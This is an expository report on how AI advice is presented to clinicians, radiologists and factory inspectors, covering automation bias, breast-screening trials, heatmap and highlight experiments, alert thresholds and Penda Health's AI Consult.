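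The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over six cases, and the second group received flawed advice in only three of them. If the errors did no harm in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Scores fell even though only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

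So training the physicians was not enough to protect them, and neither was leaving them to ask for the advice, as in one of Buçinca's forcing designs. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of these physicians might have missed the same diagnoses on their own. Strictly defined, over-reliance counts only people who abandon a right answer. That figure is unknown here, but the trial could have measured it by having the physicians record a diagnosis before they saw the advice. In a randomized test described in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice also made American clinicians less accurate on written cases, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

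Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, looked for a way to reduce automation bias without slowing everyone down. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the advice, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a score and traffic light beside each recommendation. The score and traffic light were based on the average rating from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

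The traffic light singles out advice that is likely to be wrong, unlike a pause on every case. The trial tested the two cues together, so either might account for the result. The trial may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because other models can probably detect an error that researchers insert by hand into one model's answer. If a real case misleads all the models in the same way, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

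### Sorting and safety nets in breast screening

The best evidence on these choices comes from mammography, where researchers have tested them on hundreds of thousands of women in live screening programmes. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either suspects cancer, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some programmes have added AI as another independent reader to this system of separate judgement with reconciliation. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to the conference even if neither radiologist suspected cancer. The researchers found this better than conventional reading.

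Judging separately from the AI keeps readers independent but adds to their work. MASAI, a Swedish trial, instead used AI to reduce the number of readers. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

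An expert panel reports in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and false alarms were 1.5% in both groups.

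Finding more cancers is only useful if some of them would otherwise have done harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed. The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, so the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" on Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates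 the result. There were also 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026), and 21% fewer large ones, according to AusDoc. These differences are encouraging, but the subgroups are small.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have grown and become harder to treat by then. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The European panel thinks the extra cancers would have grown, because most were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to test this, since they should find fewer cancers if AI is only detecting them earlier.

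PRAIM, in Germany, kept both radiologists and added AI tags and alerts. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for mammograms it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without help. If the radiologist judged one normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

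The safety net rarely interrupted radiologists, but it helped them find cancers. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 (0.9%) and accepted it for 1,077. After the conference, 541 of these women were recalled for further tests, and 204 had cancer. More than a third of these recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group as a whole. The 204 cancers were 12% of the cancers found in the group, although the second radiologist would have caught some of them anyway.

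After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, which is not a significant difference. The study was not randomized. Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to open the AI viewer, so Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read the scan and for what the AI predicted. This changed the results substantially. Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and a smaller lead in cancers found (6.4 against 6.0). Several checks gave results similar to the adjusted ones. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

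About 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The 7.8% increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The results also do not include interval cancers, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI that the extra detections helped.

Its effect on workload is unclear as well. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest, but the researchers could not time the readings without AI, and easy scans are quick to read anyway. They also calculated that if nobody read the scans tagged as normal, recalls would be 15% lower than without AI and detection would still be 16.7% higher. However, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in scans tagged as normal, and these would have been missed at that screening.

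A "normal" tag is AI-first advice, so PRAIM mixed two arrangements, and a hurried reader might give a tagged scan less attention. Readers may also give a scan less attention when there is no alert, if they take that to mean the scan is normal. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding some of an AI's predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, which in screening means missed disease.

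### The order of judgement on a production line

None of these tests took place in a factory. In the Siemens experiment and the Silverline pilot, the AI always judged first. Other plants may have compared this with having the person judge first without publishing the results, but for now manufacturers have to rely on evidence from medicine.

The safety net looks like the easiest arrangement to borrow. Inspectors would judge each part as they do now, and the software would show a message only when they pass a part it scores as almost certainly defective. At Silverline, where checking a unit takes about 61 seconds, a 30-second wait like the one in the meal experiment would lengthen every check by half. If the safety net instead appeared for 0.9% of units, as in Germany, and took an extra minute each time, it would add about half a second to the average check.

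A plant could test this fairly cheaply. Each morning, it could randomly choose whether inspectors see the AI's score before they judge or only afterward as a check, add parts with known defects, and count how many pass inspection. It would also need to include good parts that the AI wrongly scores as defective, to measure how often the AI's message leads inspectors to reverse a correct decision.

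## Deciding what to show with a recommendation

Whether the person or the AI judges first, the software can show a bare verdict, a score, the part of the image that looks suspicious, a written reason, or a chat window for further questions. The engineers in the semiconductor yield experiment could study an explanation of the model's predictions at length, but an inspector with ten seconds per product needs something to take in at a glance. For images, the usual choice is a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image drove the AI's prediction.

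A good explanation should raise both f and o in the joint-accuracy formula, where f is the share of right advice that people follow and o is the share of wrong advice that they override. Heatmaps raised both in a factory, but among radiologists they raised f while o was lower.

### The same test in a factory and in radiology

Senoner and colleagues ran two randomized experiments with almost the same design, both using real cases but not during live work. In the summer of 2021, the available workers of one shift at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, judged 200 images of printed circuit boards. On 28 of the boards, a component was missing, wrong or faulty. All the workers saw the AI's score, from 0 to 100, and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. About half also saw a heatmap.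 They had 35 minutes, or roughly ten seconds per image, which the researchers describe as realistic for the job.

In early 2024, 113 US radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays online, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Their score worked the same way, and 52 of them also saw a heatmap.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
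| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong advice overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong advice overridden | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

Senoner and colleagues report that heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

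The heatmap helped the factory workers mainly by making them less likely to reject good advice. Workers who saw only the AI's score made an average of about 13 mistakes in 200 images, nearly all from overriding a correct score. With the heatmap, the average was about three. The AI alone made five mistakes, so workers who saw only its score would have done better, on average, by always following it.

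The workers with heatmaps also caught more of the AI's errors, but this result rests on only five images. In total, workers with the heatmap accepted wrong advice in about 4 of 130 decisions, and those without it in about 15 of 110. The lead that workers with heatmaps had over the AI alone is also too small to mean much. If the AI had found one more of the 28 defects, its balanced accuracy would have risen by 1.8 points, enough to overtake them.

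Heatmaps did not slow the typical decision. In the factory, it took 4.9 seconds with the heatmap and 5.0 without it. In radiology, it took 10.3 seconds with the heatmap and 10.7 without it. The factory comparison leaves out six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had the score alone, so heatmaps may even have saved some time. Leaving these workers out did not create the gain in accuracy, which was 8.1 points when the researchers put back everyone they had excluded.

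This is a strong experiment compared with the rest of the evidence from manufacturing, because the researchers randomized experienced workers and gave them a copy of their real task. But it took place on a screen, with no moving line and no consequences for a missed defect. It included only 48 workers, all from one shift at one factory. Defects appeared on 14% of the boards, far more often than inspectors normally see them, which may have kept the workers alert. One of the researchers received funding from Siemens.

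Neither experiment had a group without AI, so the results can't show how much the score alone helped. Senoner and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the circuit-board task to 430 members of the public online. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. For these novices, the score accounted for more of the improvement than the heatmap. Experienced inspectors start from a higher level, so the score probably helps them less.

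### What the formula shows about the radiologists

The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so a = 0.9. Putting the radiologists' rates into the formula gives:

score only: 0.9 × 0.724 + 0.1 × 0.577 = 0.709

score and heatmap: 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.508 = 0.790

Raw accuracy therefore rose from about 71% to 79%, even though the radiologists with heatmaps overrode less of the wrong advice. Heatmaps gain 0.097 for each piece of right advice and lose 0.069 for each piece of wrong advice. The two effects cancel when

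a × 0.097 = (1 − a) × 0.069

which gives a = 0.42. If the radiologists' rates stayed the same, heatmaps would raise raw accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 42% of the time. In reality the rates would change, since nobody would go on following an AI that was wrong on every other X-ray. But the calculation explains why an average can improve while people get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Participants in the used-car experiment reacted to a fuller display in the same way.

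Per 1,000 X-rays like these, heatmaps would reduce the cases in which radiologists reject correct advice from 248 to 161, but increase the cases in which they accept wrong advice from 42 to 49. In the worst case, the 87 avoided errors would all be needless follow-up scans and the seven added errors would all be missed lesions. The heatmaps would then do more harm than good if missing a lesion is more than about 13 times as bad as ordering a needless scan.

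That worst case did not occur in the experiment. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions in both groups, and the whole gain came from healthy X-rays, of which they wrongly flagged about 23% with the heatmap and 32% without it. But a hospital whose AI misses lesions more often might not get the same result. An AI error is also harder to catch later if the radiologist accepts it, because only an override leaves a recorded disagreement that could prompt a colleague to look again.

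How the radiologists compare with the AI also depends on the measure. The radiologists with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy, but the AI had much higher raw accuracy (90% against 79%) because it rarely flagged a healthy chest. However, the AI missed two of the seven lesions. A hospital that cares most about missed lesions would prefer the radiologists' judgement, with or without the heatmap.

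Heatmaps helped factory workers catch the AI's errors but did not help radiologists, probably because the two heatmaps showed different things. The Siemens software compared each board with images of faultless boards and coloured the places where it differed. Good boards all look alike, so a worker could check a bright spot against the reference picture. The X-ray heatmap coloured the regions that counted most towards the prediction. Healthy chests vary, so a radiologist cannot use a reference picture to settle whether a bright patch is a lesion, and may take the colour as another reason to agree with the AI. This explanation is a guess. The radiologists' override rates are also based on only five images, and the seven-point difference between them may be due to chance.

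### When the highlight is in the wrong place

An AI can be right that a product is faulty while its heatmap highlights the wrong part. This happens because the software usually computes the heatmap in a separate step after the prediction, and different methods can produce different heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues compared their X-ray heatmaps with those from two other methods applied to the same predictions. The average correlation was 0.92 with one method and 0.63 with the other.

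Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested how misplaced highlights affect inspectors. They ran two experiments in a simulated chocolate factory in a Dresden laboratory, each with 30 people from a university participant pool. Participants had five seconds to find a tiny fault in a mould of 81 chocolate bars. Before each mould, they saw a message with the AI's verdict on whether the chocolate was faulty. In half of the trials with AI, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves so they could control each kind of error.

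The table shows how often participants made the wrong decision in the second experiment, which used only fractures, the hardest type of fault to see.

| What the AI did | Share of moulds | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault, box on the fault | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault, box elsewhere | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
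| Reported a fault in good chocolate | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. A well-placed box almost eliminated errors and cut the time per decision from 3.2 to 1.2 seconds, whereas a misplaced one nearly doubled the error rate. Across all moulds, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and the time per decision from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The first experiment, which had easier faults, showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

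This overall gain depends on how often each kind of error occurs. If all five rows in the table had been equally common, the error rate would have been about 23% with or without boxes. For moulds that the AI rightly reports as faulty, a calculation like the one for the radiologists gives a break-even point of about 45%, meaning that boxes reduce errors if they land on the fault more often than that. In the experiment, they did so 82% of the time.

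Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the misplaced box, which marked an intact bar, and then spent less time searching the rest of the mould (1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 without a box). They looked at the real fault in only 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box. Many concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm, so they passed the faulty chocolate. This is under-reliance, since they rejected the AI's correct verdict because its explanation was wrong.

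*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes the opposite failure, a "white box paradox" in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust wrong advice. This was unlikely in the chocolate task. Participants could see at once when a box contained no fault, so the boxes did not make them reject more good chocolate. A shadow on an X-ray is more ambiguous, and misplaced highlights can do harm in clinics. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research on mammograms in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to declare women with cancer healthy.

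The size of these effects may differ in a real factory. The participants were not inspectors, two thirds of the moulds were faulty, and nobody had to keep searching for a whole shift. An inspector who rarely sees a fault might search even less after checking an empty box, or might learn that the boxes are unreliable and search more. Still, the mechanism seems plausible for any display that directs attention to one spot.

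The first experiment also included rounds without AI, in which participants made about as many errors as they did with the bare verdict. Only the boxes improved their accuracy. Knowing that a fault exists somewhere among 81 bars is little help when the hard part is finding it. In a plant with this problem, a highlight would be more useful than a score if it is usually in the right place. Engineers can check this before installation by running the software on products with known faults and counting how often the highlight covers them. The AI's accuracy alone doesn't measure how often the highlights are wrong.

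### Charts or a chat window

Inspectors judge one item at a time, but production managers have to combine machine readings, alarms and maintenance records. They usually work with a dashboard, a screen of charts and tables that they can filter. A chatbot lets them ask questions instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compared the two in an online simulation with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries between December 2025 and February 2026. It assigned each manager to one interface by a partly random procedure that kept the groups similar. Both interfaces used the same year of synthetic factory data, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

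The managers completed three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, they compared a few values to find the day with the lowest consumption, and in the other two they had to weigh more kinds of information. The researchers scored each answer against a reference solution.

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
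| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Managers with the chatbot were clearly faster only on the easy task. They were also 7.7 points more accurate on that task, with an interval from 1.9 to 13.4 in the main analysis, although the paper's discussion treats this lead as unreliable. On the other tasks, the differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance. Managers with the chatbot reported less mental effort on all three tasks, but the gap on the hard task was less than half the gap on the easy one.

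The researchers explain that a chatbot saves people from having to find the right chart, while a dashboard keeps all the figures in view when they need to compare them. That fits the results, but so do other explanations. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard users may have caught up because they had become familiar with the dashboard. Some of the chatbot's speed may also have come from users being able to paste in the written task, whereas a factory manager has to work out the question before typing it. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted in at least part of the task, and they finished about a minute faster on average than those who did not.

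The scores on the harder tasks are also uncertain, because more than one answer could have been reasonable. The researchers planted no wrong answers, so the experiment can't show which interface makes mistakes easier to catch. Managers in the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they would act on their system's information alone. The chatbot group was more willing to rely on its system if they could first verify the output with another tool. A chatbot that links each answer to the chart behind it would make this check easy. The researchers recommend such a combination but did not test it. One of them has a senior role at Zerynth, the company whose analytics product inspired the dashboard.

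### Explanations for clinicians

Numbers and written reasons have helped less consistently than highlights on circuit boards. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or statements of uncertainty, with both good and bad effects. The review by Jackson and colleagues also found mixed results.

Explanations may be most useful where clinicians would otherwise ignore good advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) compared how accurately clinicians chose insulin doses with different kinds of help. A plain AI recommendation improved their accuracy very little, but one with a reasonable explanation improved it significantly. The researchers suggest that doctors may be unwilling to accept help from a system whose reasoning they can't see. If so, the explanation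 mainly made them more willing to follow the advice. A dose recommendation is also harder to check at a glance than a mark on an image, so the reason behind it may be the only thing a doctor can judge.

Much other research asks clinicians about trust or preferences. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a review in which explanations raised trust if they were clear, short and clinically relevant, but had no effect or lowered it if they were confusing or demanding. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations. Designers can use these findings to keep explanations short, but higher trust improves decisions only if the advice is reliable.

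Showing an explanation only on request would save time, and some clinicians want this. A participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, expected to open the explanation only when the AI's risk rating differed from their own. This would help settle disagreements, but a clinician who makes the same mistake as the AI would see no disagreement and so wouldn't open the explanation that might have revealed the mistake. A hospital could partly address this by opening the explanation automatically for a few high-risk decisions, though clinicians would then have more to read.

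Industrial users seem to want practical help as much as insight into the model. Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025), in *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, asked 15 professionals at an aerospace company to sort 15 features of a planning tool by whether each made the tool easier to understand. Participants gave the highest priority to transparent algorithms. They also valued feedback on their inputs and error messages that told them what to do next, and they saw technical jargon as a hindrance. The study measured opinions, not performance, but jargon and unhelpful error messages are easy to fix.

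Evidence from live work is thinner because trials there usually test several features together. The Swedish and German breast-screening studies combined marks on suspicious areas with sorting, and neither tested the same AI advice without the marks. The extra cancers that radiologists found therefore can't be credited to the marks. Operators at Silverline also saw marked defects, and no comparison group saw only a verdict.

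*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) proposes the comparison that is needed. One group of clinicians would see only the prediction, a second would also see an explanation, and a third would see both along with a statement of how uncertain the AI is. The researchers would record decision quality, overrides, and cases of automation bias. When the explanation is a highlight, they should also record whether it was in the right place.

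## Setting when an alert interrupts

Software can give the same advice quietly or insistently. A person can ignore an icon at the edge of the screen, but must acknowledge an interruptive alert before continuing work. A hard stop blocks an action, such as a prescription, until the person meets a condition or someone else approves. People notice insistent messages more often, but every wrong one wastes time, and after enough of them people develop alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts unread. Whoever installs the system has to decide how likely or how serious a problem must be before the software interrupts, and when during the work it should interrupt.

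### How many alerts are right

When a problem is rare, even a fairly accurate AI produces mostly false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who do not. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 patients are ill, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%. The software then alerts on 16 of the 20 ill patients and on 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Of these 114 alerts, only 16 (14%) are right. If p is the share of patients who are ill,

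share of alerts that are right = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the same software would give 240 alerts per 1,000 patients, and 160 of them (67%) would be correct. A hospital or factory therefore can't predict how many false alarms to expect from a vendor's sensitivity and specificity figures alone. It also needs to know how common the problem is among its own patients or products.

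Most systems calculate a risk score and issue an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also interrupts people with more false alarms. The table extends the example to two more hypothetical thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right alerts | False alarms | Share right | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 97% | 12 | 29 | 29% | 8 |
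| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 245 | 7% | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds four more ill patients but adds 69 false alarms, or about 17 for each additional patient. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds another three but adds 49 false alarms for each. That may still be worthwhile if the illness is deadly and a check takes ten seconds.

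Alert fatigue affects which threshold is best, because an alert helps only if someone reads it. If clinicians act on 90% of alerts at the high threshold, 60% at the middle one and 35% at the low one, they help about 11, 10 and 7 ill patients respectively. The high threshold then helps the most patients, even though the AI misses more ill patients at that setting than at the other two. The middle threshold would help more only if clinicians acted on more than about two thirds of its alerts. Choosing a good threshold therefore requires measuring how clinicians respond to alerts as well as how accurate the AI is.

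### A pop-up or an icon

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that shows how much the form of an alert can matter. The neurology clinics in the trial, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, did not ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, a statistical model used the patient's record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the estimate reached the 2% threshold in 596 of 7,732 visits.

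The software randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two displays. One showed a pop-up and a label in the patient's side panel. The other showed only the label, which clinicians could hover over to open the same message. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits (42%) with the pop-up and in 12 of 307 (4%) with the label alone (odds ratio 17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8).

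These decisions were measured by clicks in the alert, and the pop-up's advantage over the label is smaller if only written assessments count. The records contained an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the label. Clinicians documented no assessment in 58 of the 121 visits where they chose to assess after a pop-up. They may have asked the patient without writing it down, or clicked only to dismiss the message.

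The label may have done worse than no alert. A year earlier, without either display, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. Because the trial randomized visits, the same clinician could see a pop-up for one patient and only a label for the next. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a pop-up as reassurance. But the trial had no group without alerts during the same months, so the difference from the year before may have another cause.

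The trial was too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts, so it is unknown whether the pop-ups protected anyone. The records showed no attempts in either group within 30 days, although the model's average risk estimate of about 3.4% implies about 19 among the 561 patients. Either the model overstated the risk in these clinics, or patients received care elsewhere that the records did not capture. If the estimates were too high, the clinics would need a higher alert threshold to get the share of correct alerts they expected.

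The trial also provides little evidence about alert fatigue, because its 71 clinicians received only 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each. A hospital that copied the design for ten other risks would interrupt clinicians much more often and might not get the same response.

### Alerts that delayed or failed to improve care

Two trials that predate current AI tested stronger or more frequent alerts in hospitals. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, randomized 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. For one group, a software alert blocked almost all orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding.

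Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the hard stops, compared with 14% of the corresponding cases in the other group. But the trial ended early because four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately received it late. There were 194 hard stops, so about one in 50 led to a serious delay. The trial's main outcome was prescribing rather than bleeding, so its results don't show whether the blocks prevented more harm than they caused. The rule was generally correct because the combination is dangerous, but waiting was more dangerous for a few patients.

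Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a milder design with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. When a clinician opened the record of a patient whose kidney function had suddenly worsened, a pop-up showed the change and offered suitable orders. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury.

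At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care. These hospitals contributed only 765 patients, and the measured changes in care did not explain the deaths. The difference may be due to chance, since it comes from comparing separate hospitals, but it is too large to dismiss. The trial also fits the earlier point about remedies, because clinicians have no specific drug for most acute kidney injury and an earlier alert may give them little to do.

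### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of prompt that Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders to its patient record. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%, although other quality programmes were running at the same time. The rules covered only some common conditions.

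In February 2024, Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Poor advice was probably not the main reason they didn't use it more. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, rated the AI's response above neutral in 85, and found no unsafe responses. In many cases, clinicians had received correct advice but had not acted on it.

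The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks every visit in the background:

1. The clinician fills in a field of the record, such as the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician leaves the field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
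4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the entry or leaves it as it is. After a change, the software checks it again.

A red alert is therefore interruptive but not a hard stop, since a clinician can acknowledge it and carry on with the original plan.

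Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. At first it considered checking the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking too early is no better, because the software then flags information as missing before the clinician has had time to enter it.

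Testing also revealed a loop of alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still writing the notes, the software treated the click acknowledging it as a sign that the clinician had left the notes. It then checked the unfinished notes, found gaps and produced another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Engineers fixed the loop by excluding these clicks from the events that start a check.

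Smaller choices affected how much the tool disturbed clinicians. An early design had only red pop-ups, so moderate problems either interrupted the clinician or went unmentioned. It also lacked the green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. After the launch, responses slowed because so many clinicians were using the tool at once, and engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda prioritized speed over the better reasoning of slower models because advice that arrives after the decision is hard to use.

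Penda set the boundary between AI Consult's alert colours through written instructions with definitions and examples, not a numerical threshold. Missing vital signs count as red, because clinicians can hardly choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Missing details of the patient's history also produced red alerts at first. These were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far longer notes than the clinics normally keep, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

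Doctors can read and edit such instructions without a programmer. But nobody can calculate in advance how a new sentence will change sensitivity or specificity, so the clinic has to test each revision on real records. Retesting is also wise after a switch to a new model, because the same examples may produce different results.

Korom and colleagues checked the colours against independent physicians' judgements. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in visits that ended with each colour.

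| Part of the visit | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative for diagnosis and treatment but almost uninformative for tests, although few visits ended red in that category. If more data gave the same result, Penda could turn the red alerts about tests into yellow ones and lose little. The last column shows that a third of visits with a green tick for treatment still contained an error by the physicians' standard, so clinicians shouldn't read the tick as approval.

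### What the alerts changed in live care

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. After some had left the company, 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it took part. For the comparison group, the software ran in "shadow mode", checking each visit and storing the result without showing anything. The published total is 39,849 visits. The paper's tables add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits in the size of the AI group, but the difference is too small to matter.

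A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with the tool during the familiarization month and during the main period, which began on 1 March.

| Kind of error | Reduction, first month | Reduction, main period | 95% confidence interval, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
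| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The main-period figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

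The effect on diagnosis and treatment was larger in the main period, when an active rollout was under way. Colleagues coached users, and managers showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the first weeks, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red result, so many clinicians with the tool either did not see the alerts or did not act on them. The share later fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% without it. The improvement can't be attributed to coaching alone, because Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable during the first month. The intervals for the effects in the two periods also overlap.

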